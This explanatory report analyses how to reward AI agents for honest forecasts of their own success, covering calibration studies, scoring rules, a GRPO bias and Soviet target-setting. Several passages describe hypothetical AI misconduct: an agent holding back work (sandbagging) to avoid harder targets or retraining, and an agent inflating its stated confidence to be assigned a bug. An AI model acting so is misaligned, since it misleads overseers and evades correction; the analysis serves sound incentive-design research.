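Protecting against sabotage becomes expensive with many forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme will in the worst case cost the principal an amount proportional to n times the cost of a scheme without that protection. Suppose, for example, that employees revise a shared forecast one after another, and the company pays each of them for the change in the Brier reward that their revision brings. The payments largely cancel from one employee to the next, so the total stays small however many take part. But an employee who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.2 gains 0.77 if the launch fails and loses 0.63 if it succeeds. To remove the motive for sabotage, the company would have to promise that employee at least 1.40 for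 a successful launch. It doesn't know in advance who will be in this position, so it has to make a similar promise to everyone who could delay the product.

The overpayment hardly matters for one coding agent in training, because there is only one forecaster and its reward is a number in a program, so the company loses nothing by making the reward for success larger. Shi and colleagues also find a similar overpayment when the forecasters can take only certain actions, or when the scheme's designer is uncertain what the principal wants. Uncertainty about what the principal wants makes the simple condition less reliable, because A(c) ≥ B(c) protects the company only if the company prefers the outcome that the program records as success.

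## How well AI systems predict their own success, before and after training

An agent trained only to succeed gets the same reward whatever it reports, so this training gives it no incentive to report accurately. Researchers have asked many such models to estimate their chances of success. The estimates are nearly always too high, though they usually contain some information about which tasks the model will succeed at.

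Most of these studies measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the reports by stated probability into bins, usually ten, and find the gap between the average report and the success rate in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin. An ECE of 0.2 means that the stated probabilities differ from the success rates by about 20 percentage points on average.

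### Models with no training in self-assessment

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at either, although the Claude models did improve from one to the next. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this test so that reasoning models could not solve a task before predicting whether they would succeed.

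Another experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine work contracts in a row, which paid $1 for a working program and cost $1 for a broken one. It could decline any contract and could see the earlier contracts and their results. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average. By the ninth contract, every model's average reported chance of success was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts and was making a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious, but it was no better at distinguishing tasks it could solve from tasks it couldn't.

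The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but the models earned less than they could have because those probabilities were too high. The fit between decisions and stated probabilities is also some evidence that the probabilities are connected to whatever drives the models' choices, a connection we have to assume if we want to call a report honest.

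Barkan and colleagues had ten models predict their own success after every action as they worked on 500 real software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the first step, although the researchers had expected the predictions to improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

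Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found much the same with newer models and harder tasks. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model attempted each task. Another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The table shows the results.

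| Model | Tasks solved | Average report after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished fix did not help any of the three models tell successes from failures, and it may have made them worse at it. The differences are well within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from how hard the task was. Before one task, the assessing model estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an internal name it could not look up. After it read a tidy fix that in fact failed, its estimate rose to 82%.

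Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on the tasks Claude went on to solve.

Telling the assessing model to look for bugs lowered its reports and cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's reports fell by the same amount on working and broken fixes, so it got no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of the original reports, fitted to known outcomes, brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01. A company with enough past results can therefore correct the level of an agent's reports without retraining. This correction doesn't change the order of the reports, so it cannot improve an AUROC of 0.58.

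### Where things stood in late 2026

Models became far more capable during 2026, but their self-assessments did not improve to match. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) describes a model that chose which open conjectures in geometric analysis to attempt and reported its probability of resolving each one. Across the 87 problems analyzed, the reported probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, which is impressive for open research problems but only about a sixth of what it predicted.

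The reports could still have helped a principal decide which problems to try first. Their AUROC was about 0.71, but this figure is rough because at least five of the solved problems came in two linked groups. Under the Brier score, the reports would have done worse than reporting 0.1 for every problem, which would have scored about 0.09. Their average penalty was at least 0.26, because an average squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error.

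GPT-5.5 did better on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives it a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.192 on 46 reports. That sample is too small to show much, because even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance if its 46 reports were spread evenly over ten bins. The researchers then chose a better harness, meaning the prompts and tools around the model. Calibration clearly improved on new tasks of the same kind, but the improvement on unrelated tasks could have been chance.

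A better design is to run each task several times, because a single attempt gives only a 0 or a 1, while the success rate over many attempts estimates the task's success probability. *Blind Spots* (2026) does this for terminal tasks, comparing the average of five advance reports with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

### Training on success plus Brier

Damani and colleagues tested whether a combined reward could fix these problems. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, the dataset in which some questions lack the texts needed to answer them. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of where it might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for success alone. They tested both on new HotpotQA questions with all the relevant texts present, and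 on six datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense that neither had trained on.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Success only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Success + Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on success alone was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model that claimed to be certain of nearly every answer would get similar scores. Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

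The written analysis accounts for only a little of the difference in calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for success to analyse its uncertainty before reporting, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward still had an ECE of only 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

On unfamiliar tasks the combined reward helped much less. The model's ECE of 0.21 was about half that of the other models but seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. Its AUROC barely changed, at 0.68 against 0.69. So its confidence still separated its better answers from its worse ones, but no longer matched how often they were right. This is roughly what one should expect, because a scoring rule rewards the numbers that fit the training tasks. If answers that come with a particular internal signal are right 60% of the time in training,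 the model learns to report 0.6 for them, and nothing in the reward corrects that number for another dataset where such answers are right 35% of the time.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the model was again less well calibrated on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.10 on mathematics. They also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but was often higher on unfamiliar questions.

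A company that moves an agent to a new kind of work should therefore collect some outcomes from that work before it relies on the agent's probabilities.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

A report at the end of a task comes too late to help decide whether to stop an agent halfway. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained agents to state, with each action, their confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The agents, also built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, worked in three text simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

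Once the attempt ends, the program scores all those reports against the same final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A report of c earns 1 − (c − Y)². If an agent reports 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.1, and the attempt fails, the three steps earn 0.64, 0.84 and 0.99. The best report at each step is the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. Scoring each action as right or wrong would be much harder, because most such tasks can be done in many ways.

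Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts by an untrained agent. The table gives the AUROC of the step reports and of a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Simulation | Before training | After training | Step number and length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

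Training improved the agent's predictions in every case, but in two of the three simulations a formula that didn't use the agent's reports did better. This is because successful attempts end when the agent reaches its goal, while failing ones tend to continue until the steps run out. When the untrained agent worked live in ALFWorld, 20% of its attempts succeeded, but those attempts made up only 5.7% of its steps, so successes were about a quarter as long as failures. An agent still working at step 20 is probably failing, which can be predicted from the step count alone.

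An agent can legitimately use this information, because its chance of success does fall as its steps run out, and an honest report should fall too. But this tells the principal only what a step counter would. Training also added some information beyond that. After Hathidara statistically removed the part of the reports that step number and length could explain, the trained agents' AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained agents' values were close to 0.5.

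### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can predict success well because it knows which tasks are hard, or because it can tell when an attempt is going wrong. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half are hard and succeed 10% of the time. If the agent always reports 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones, its reports are perfectly calibrated and have an overall AUROC of 0.90. But successful and failed attempts at the same task get identical reports, so the AUROC within a task is 0.5. A company could use these reports to choose which tasks to assign, but not to decide which attempts to interrupt.

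To separate the ability to predict which tasks an agent will fail from the ability to predict which attempts at the same task will fail, Hathidara trained agents on their own live attempts in ALFWorld and then ran each of 128 new tasks several times. Over the first three steps, where step number predicts almost nothing, the overall AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no statistically significant changes. These results suggest that the agents learned to predict which tasks they would fail but not which attempts, although few tasks had both a success and a failure to compare, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

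After training, the agent's reports also predicted success earlier in a task. In a test of 64 tasks with randomness switched off, the untrained agent reported exactly 0.5 at the first step of every task. After training, first-step reports had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. In TextWorld, early reports also improved somewhat within tasks, but Hathidara could not establish that the scoring rule caused this. The agent had also learned to state its confidence in the right format more often.

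Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, as Hathidara acknowledges. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But when only about 5% of steps belong to successful attempts, an agent that always reports 0.05 has an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05. A better sign of progress is that among the 10% of early steps with the highest reports, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents still solved about a fifth of their tasks, so there was no sign that they had started failing on purpose.

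### A small bonus that makes the best report dishonest

Hathidara worried that training would push all the reports to 0 or 1, and in some runs added a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to prevent it. The bonus is largest, at 0.1, for a report of 0.5, and falls to zero at both ends of the scale. With it, an agent with success probability p expects

1 − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) + 0.4c(1 − c)

for each report. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives 2(p − c) + 0.4(1 − 2c) = 0, and so the best report is

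c = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

The reward is no longer proper. An agent with a 90% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 0.79, and an agent that is certain to fail does so by reporting 0.14. The honest report is still the best one only when the chance of success is 50%. A company that installs fixes rated at 0.8 or more would therefore reject a fix with a 90% chance of working, because the agent would rate it at about 0.79.

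This distortion seems to be visible in the results. The formula is linear, so it also applies to averages. With about 5% of steps leading to success, the reports that earn the most reward should average about 0.18. The average report was 0.16 in the two live ALFWorld runs with this bonus, and 0.08 in two runs with a second bonus, which rewarded differing from the average report on the same task. ECE was 0.11 with the first bonus and 0.05 with the second. The second bonus is also flawed, since it rewards an agent for exaggerating differences. None of the live runs used a strictly proper reward, so the study cannot show how well one would have worked.

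Hathidara compared proper and improper rewards on the recorded WebShop attempts. Six rewards, including the Brier, logarithmic and linear rules, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with widely overlapping margins of error. Without any reward for the reports, the AUROC was 0.56. Hathidara concludes that having such a reward matters more than its exact form.

That is fair for ranking, but AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. The formula (p + 0.2)/1.4 changes every report except 0.5, but it rises with p, so the order and the AUROC stay the same. Even the linear rule can leave the AUROC unchanged. Under that rule, the agent with easy and hard tasks does best by reporting 1 on the easy tasks and 0 on the hard ones. Its AUROC is still 0.90, although every report is now ten percentage points away from the true success rate. Finding out whether properness matters therefore requires comparing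 the reports with the success rates. A company may not need a proper rule if it only wants to know which fix to check first, but it does need one to know whether a fix is 90% or 99% likely to work.

### Why training can miss the honest report

Even when honest reporting has the highest expected reward, a training algorithm may not find it. One obstacle is noise in the rewards. Under success plus Brier, an agent with success probability 0.7 expects 0.49 from reporting 0.7 and 0.48 from reporting 0.8, but the reward for a single attempt differs by about 1.5 points depending on whether the attempt succeeds. You would need nearly 40,000 independent attempts with each report to tell from average rewards alone, with a margin of two standard errors, that 0.7 is better. Real training does better by pooling what it learns across similar tasks, but correcting the last few percentage points of error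 raises the expected reward very little.

The algorithm can also be biased. Much of the work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that a routine step in GRPO can make a proper scoring rule reward overconfidence.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response receives a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The division is meant to put easy and hard questions on a common scale. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

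Suppose a model is forecasting an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Half the responses in the group report a probability of 0.65 and the other half report 0.75. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, and all the responses are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.65 | Reward for 0.75 | Standard deviation | 0.75 minus group average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
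| Event happens (70%) | −0.1225 | −0.0625 | 0.03 | +0.03 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.4225 | −0.5625 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −1 |
| Average over both | | | | 0 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the higher report gains 0.03 seven times in ten and loses 0.07 three times in ten. These cancel exactly, as they should when the reports are centred on the honest one. The Brier score works because a high report loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. The higher report now gains 1 when the event happens and loses 1 when it doesn't, so it gains on average, and training moves the reports upward. The same thing happens wherever the reports are clustered, so they keep rising. In effect, the algorithm has replaced the Brier score with the linear rule, which pushes reports to 0 or 1.

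Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen with the logarithmic rule. In an artificial task with known probabilities, a simple model trained with GRPO learned to report the highest available value, 0.99, whenever the true probability was above one half, and 0.01 whenever it was below. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division by the group's standard deviation. They then trained Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using real experimental results. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Checking only whether the reports fell on the correct side of one half would have missed the problem, because the models scored a similar 67% and 68% on that measure. Models trained with two other common algorithms, neither of which uses this division, were also well calibrated. The researchers calculated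 the advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias, but they did not train a model with it.

When an agent forecasts its own work, some attempts in a group may succeed while others fail. The same standard deviation then applies to both successes and failures, and the bias may take a different form. But a model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, and can't tell which kind it is facing. If it is always right on 70% of a set of similar-looking questions and always wrong on the rest, every group has a single outcome and the arithmetic in the table applies in full.

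The easy remedy is to leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues did in the training that produced an ECE of 0.03. The bias may also help explain one of Hathidara's results, though Hathidara did not test the division separately. On recorded WebShop attempts, where all the reports in a group shared one outcome, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others reached 0.80 and 0.88.

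### Learning to answer and learning to report

The two parts of a combined reward, one for correct answers and one for calibration, may also interfere with each other. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that they do. Suppose a model is overconfident but more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training it to answer correctly makes right answers more common, which raises its average confidence because it is more confident in those answers. But training it to be calibrated should lower its average confidence.

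The proof is less general than it sounds, because it holds the model's accuracy fixed when working out which way calibration pushes the model. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and reports 0.9 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 too high. If its accuracy improves to 50%, its average confidence rises to 0.85 but the gap shrinks to 0.35, so getting better at the task has made it less overconfident. This is true in general, because turning a wrong answer into a right one raises that answer's score from 0 to 1, and the model's confidence in it can't rise by more than 1.

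Interference could still arise in practice, because standard training applies one reward to everything in a response. Sound reasoning therefore gets less reinforcement if a poorly judged confidence follows it. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues train the reasoning and answer only on whether the answer is correct, and the stated confidence only on its accuracy.

The comparison used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a model trained on success alone and then asked for its confidence got 40.0% right. Training with the combined reward gave 32.8%, and training with separate rewards gave 41.6%. The gap between success alone and the combined reward amounts to only about two problems. Across all five mathematics tests, accuracy averaged 57.4% with success alone, 56.5% with the combined reward and 60.8% with separate rewards. The combined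 reward did better than success alone on three of the five, and separate rewards gave slightly better calibration than the combined reward. The evidence for interference is stronger in programming, where the combined reward lowered accuracy on all three tests. On one of them, the model solved 26.7% of the problems with the combined reward, compared with 32.0% for success alone and 31.4% for separate rewards.

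In principle, separating the rewards also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because the part of the response that contains the answer earns nothing from an accurate prediction of failure. But Ma and colleagues reward the confidence with the linear rule, which is not a proper scoring rule, and apply it to a target that mixes the outcome of the response with the success rate of the whole group. Suppose the two have equal weight, the group's success rate is 70%, and the model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The target is then 0.85 after a success and 0.35 after a failure. Success is more likely, so the best report under the linear rule is 0.85, although the honest one is 0.7. The paper's theorem that the reports will match the model's accuracy assumes a strictly proper rule, which could replace the linear one while keeping the rewards separate.

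## Forecasting how much will be achieved: targets, effort and future expectations

A company may also want to know how much an agent will achieve, such as how many bugs it will close, what a project will cost, or when it will finish. Economists studied similar forecasts by Soviet factory managers, who knew much more than central planners about what their factories could produce.

Under the old Soviet system, managers earned a bonus for meeting a target, so they had an incentive to persuade the planners that output would be low. The planners could have dropped targets and paid for output alone, but Weitzman points out in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that other factories needed to know in advance what they would receive. A shortage of some part could be a disaster, and an unplanned surplus was almost worthless.

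### A bonus that rises with the target

A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and paid them more for choosing higher ones. The planners first announce a tentative target T₀ and a bonus B₀ for reaching it. The manager then chooses a target T, and each unit above T₀ adds β to the planned bonus. Finally, the factory produces an amount y. Each unit above the chosen target adds α, and each missing unit costs γ. The manager receives

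B₀ + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if y is at least T, and

B₀ + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if y is below T.

The scheme requires 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

Suppose α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3, and a manager knows that the factory will produce 110 units. The manager earns the most by setting a target of 110. If the target is 100, the last ten units earn 0.7 each instead of 1. If it is 120, the ten extra units promised earn 1 each but then cost 1.3 each because they aren't produced.

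To see what happens when the manager is uncertain, we can rewrite the bonus as B₀ + β(y − T₀), which depends only on output, minus a penalty for the error in the target. The penalty is (β − α)(y − T) if output exceeds the target and (γ − β)(T − y) if it falls short. So the bonus is a combined reward, like success plus Brier.

Suppose the manager raises the target by one unit. If the factory would reach the target anyway, the manager gains β − α. If it would fall short, the manager loses γ − β. At the best target the expected gain and loss are equal. Writing P for the probability of reaching the target,

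P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β), which gives P = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With values of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, P is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the manager sets the target at the median output, which actual output is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the planners raise γ to 3.7 and keep the other two values the same, P becomes 2.7/3, or 0.9, and the manager chooses a cautious target with a 10% chance of a shortfall.

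The table gives the expected penalty for a factory whose output is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120.

| Target | Expected penalty, γ = 1.3 | Expected penalty, γ = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 84 | 4.92 | 5.40 |
| 90 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| 110 | 3.75 | 30.75 |

With γ = 1.3, the penalty is 0.3 times the absolute error, which is the linear rule. Reporting the median minimizes the expected penalty under this rule. For a yes-or-no outcome, the median is 0 or 1 unless the odds are exactly even, but for an amount it is a sensible forecast.

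The median may still not be the forecast the principal wants. If a project has an 80% chance of taking 10 days and a 20% chance of taking 50, the median is 10 days but the average is 18. Penalizing the squared error would encourage the agent to report the average, but it can also discourage further work. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bug it closes, minus 0.05 times the squared error of its forecast. If it forecast 100 and has already closed 110, closing another would earn 1 but add 1.05 to the penalty, so it stops, even if further work takes no effort. Under the Soviet scheme, another unit always increases the bonus, by either α or γ. The corresponding condition for forecasts of success or failure is that success must be rewarded at least as much as failure.

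Weitzman suggested using the same scheme for costs. A government might hire a firm to build an experimental nuclear reactor largely to find out what such a reactor costs. If the firm bears a larger share of overruns than it keeps of savings, it will want a high initial estimate. If y is set to the negative of the cost, the Soviet formula gives the firm a reason to state its best estimate at the start.

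### When effort can raise output

So far the manager has only predicted output. Now suppose the manager can add units through extra effort, and considers the effort for each unit as bad as losing 1.3 of bonus. Suppose also that the planners have set γ at 3.7. Whenever output would fall short, the manager makes up the difference, because each missing unit would reduce the bonus by 3.7 and the effort to produce it is only as bad as losing 1.3.

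This also raises the best target from 84 to 100, because a shortfall now effectively costs the manager 1.3, which replaces 3.7 in the formula. In the half of all years when output would have been below 100, the manager raises it to exactly 100. The formula now gives the probability of reaching the target without extra effort. If extra effort cost less than β, the manager would promise the most that effort could deliver.

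Output can also gather at the target because managers who could exceed it choose not to. A manager who is ahead of plan earns only 0.7 for each further unit and will stop if the effort of producing it outweighs that reward. A coding agent could behave the same way if its training penalized computing time, working hard to reach the number of bugs it had forecast and then stopping.

Planners may welcome this effort. Weitzman argues that it makes the target more useful, because others can count on the target being met. But the effort also makes the forecasts hard to check. In the example, the manager's target is the median of what the factory would produce with ordinary effort, yet the factory reaches it every year. A planner who looked only at the record would conclude that the manager had been understating capacity.

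The payments determine whether stopping at the target is wasteful. Weitzman recommends setting β to the social value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected unit, and γ to the damage from an unexpected shortage. The manager then stops only when another unit is worth less than the effort it takes. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the three numbers.

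### Hedging between performance and prediction

Risk aversion is another reason to forecast low. Under the Soviet scheme, poor output already means a small bonus, and a low target keeps the bonus from shrinking further. Weitzman shows that a risk-averse manager chooses a more cautious target than the formula implies.

The same hedging can occur when the reward is success plus Brier. Suppose a test-taker with a 70% chance of passing is paid 1 for taking part and another 1 for passing, minus the Brier score of the forecast, and values money by its square root, a common way to represent a dislike of risk. The best report is then about 0.58. Compared with reporting an honest 0.7, this earns 0.09 less after a pass but 0.15 more after a failure, when the test-taker has less money and so values extra money more. Without the payment for passing, the best report would be about 0.65, so paying for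 performance makes the forecast less honest.

The distortion affects only the report, since the test-taker still gains by passing. Even if people paid this way gave low forecasts, an AI system trained to maximize average reward might not.

### The ratchet effect

The Soviet scheme left a second problem unsolved, as Weitzman acknowledged. Planners used this year's output to set next year's target, so a manager who did conspicuously well would face a harder target later and had a reason to hold back now. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The reform tried to weaken it by fixing the numbers for each year at the start of a five-year plan, which lengthened the delay between a good result and a harder target.

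Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, returned to the problem with a model covering many periods. Its logic is easiest to follow with a plain bonus of b for each unit above the target. Suppose that each year the planners raise the target by a fraction λ of any excess. One more unit today earns b today, raises next year's target by λ, and has a steadily shrinking effect on later targets. If the manager discounts future income at a rate i per year, the lost bonuses are worth bλ/(λ + i) today, and what remains is

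b × i/(λ + i).

If the planners add half of any excess to the target and the manager discounts at 10% a year, the manager values an extra unit at only a sixth of the official bonus, b. A manager who cared only about this year would value it at the full b.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, studied planners who announce in advance how they will revise targets and then follow that plan. According to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, he showed that revising targets this way is generally better than a fixed scheme, despite the ratchet effect.

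The rearranged bonus formula also shows how planners can raise a target without reducing the manager's pay. The tentative target T₀ affects that pay only through B₀ − βT₀, so the planners can offset each one-unit increase in T₀ by raising B₀ by β. They then give up the saving they would have made by demanding more for the same money.

### Planners who cannot keep a promise

Freixas and colleagues thought that real planners rarely commit to keeping a scheme. A planner may be replaced by someone who doesn't honour the old promises. So they modelled a planner who can choose a new scheme each period, and a firm that foresees this.

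An example loosely based on their model shows when a factory hides its ability. Producing y units costs an ordinary factory y²/2 and a productive one y²/4. The planner pays 1 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 0.5. The ordinary factory does best by making one unit, which lets it break even, while the productive factory does best by making two, for a profit of 0.5.

If the productive factory works at full capacity in the first year, the planner learns what it can do and raises the charge to 1 in the second, so that it too only breaks even. If it makes just one unit in the first year, it earns 0.25, but the planner takes it for an ordinary factory and leaves the charge alone. The factory can then make two units in the final year and earn 0.5. Hiding its capacity earns it 0.75 over the two years, compared with 0.5 for working at full capacity from the start. The factory therefore hides its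 capacity unless it values next year's income at less than half of this year's.

The planner can respond by raising the first-year bonus, so that the productive factory gives up more by imitating the ordinary one. It gives up 0.25 at a bonus of 1 per unit, but about 0.56 at a bonus of 1.5, which is more than the 0.5 it could gain later. Freixas and colleagues find that, in a wide class of cases, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were no later periods. They also report that the ratchet effect persists in their model under the new Soviet scheme.

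The size of the effect depends on how the bonus is designed. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) examined managers who receive a fixed sum for reaching the target and more for exceeding it. These managers produce below capacity only under certain conditions, and a planner can use the ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing.

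### Factories, offices and the laboratory

Little is known about how well the 1971 scheme worked. Weitzman mentions scattered reports of enterprises that had trouble understanding it, and of planners who were unsure how strictly to apply the formula when something unforeseen happened. Managers mostly kept the target that the planners had first proposed, which suggests that letting them choose a target revealed little new information. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides, blames the ratchet effect for the scheme's failure. That may be right, but it is hard to separate that effect from the other problems. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, concluded that even the broader reforms of 1965 had no lasting impact on the system.

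Honest forecasts could also bring penalties that were not part of any bonus formula. Kushnirsky (1982), who had headed a forecasting group in Soviet Ukraine, describes a principle that targets should be higher than managers would set for themselves. His group forecast that Ukrainian agriculture could grow by no more than 16–18% between 1976 and 1980, while the draft plan called for 25%. A senior planner rejected the forecast, saying that such low growth was unacceptable even if the forecast was right. The head of the department for light industry lost his job after he declined to raise a projection of 20%, though Kushnirsky allows that earlier failures may have counted against him. These were planning officials, not factory managers on the bonus scheme, but they worked in the same system, where it was safer to miss a target and find an excuse than to predict the failure. A bonus formula cannot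 make honest forecasts worthwhile if the principal punishes them by other means.

Ratchets also occur in capitalist firms. Freixas and colleagues give the example of the efficient typist who soon gets more work than anyone else. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes a firm that installs new equipment when nobody yet knows how much a worker should produce with it. It makes sense for the firm to adjust the standard as it gains experience, but workers who expect this have a reason to go slowly. Workplace studies going back to 1931 document workers restricting their output. Jensen (2003) argues that company budgeting teaches managers to lie, and that they carry the habit into their other dealings within the organisation.

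Records from real firms are difficult to interpret, because a target may rise and performance fall for unrelated reasons. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the usual statistical tests can detect a ratchet effect where there is none. Laboratory experiments avoid some of this difficulty. In the experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Ratchet effects were substantial when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. An AI system in training has no such competition for its work, and nor did Soviet managers, who could not leave for another planner.

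### When a trained AI would hold back

A ratchet effect requires an agent that loses something later by doing well now. The training described in the previous two sections doesn't meet this condition, because the reward for each attempt depends only on that attempt. In terms of Weitzman's formula, the discount rate is infinite, and an extra unit of output keeps its full value. The group average in GRPO rises as the model improves, but the algorithm doesn't account for how later responses will be graded when it reinforces a response.

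Rewards that span several periods would change this. Suppose a coding agent works for twelve weeks in a single rollout. Its reward each week is the number of bugs it closes minus that week's target, and each week's output becomes the next week's target. Each bug closed in the first eleven weeks then adds 1 to that week's reward and takes 1 from the next, so the total reward is the last week's output minus the first week's target. If effort is penalized even slightly, the agent's best policy is to do nothing until week twelve. The company could avoid this by fixing all twelve targets before the rollout begins.

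An agent might also hold back without such a reward, if training had left it with goals that extend beyond the current task. It might want to keep the company from giving it more work next month, or from retraining it after a strong result. Fixing the targets within a rollout would not remove that motive, because those consequences would come after the rollout ends.

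## When the report decides whether the AI gets the task

The company from the earlier examples can use its coding agent's self-assessments to give the agent the bugs it is likely to fix and send the others to an engineer. But if the agent reports a 30% chance of fixing a bug and an engineer takes it instead, the company never learns whether the agent would have succeeded, so it can't score the 30% prediction.

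Suppose the agent gets a bug to fix if it reports at least 0.5. The program scores the report only in that case, and gives a reward of 0 when the engineer takes over.

### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Under success plus Brier, an agent that reports c and gets the bug has an expected reward of 2pc − c², where p is its probability of success. If an agent with p = 0.4 honestly reports 0.4, the bug goes to the engineer and the agent receives 0. If it reports 0.5, it gets the bug and its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.

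Any agent whose chance of fixing a bug is between 0.25 and 0.5 gains in the same way. It does best to report exactly 0.5, the smallest exaggeration that gets it assigned the bug. If all chances in that range are equally common, agents will fix only about 37.5% of the bugs they rate at 0.5.

Raising the bar doesn't help much. If the bar is at t, an agent that reports t expects a reward of 2pt − t², which is positive whenever p is above t/2. To keep out every agent with less than an even chance of success, the company would have to set the bar at 1. Every agent with a better than even chance would then report 1, so the company couldn't tell a 55% chance from a 99% chance.

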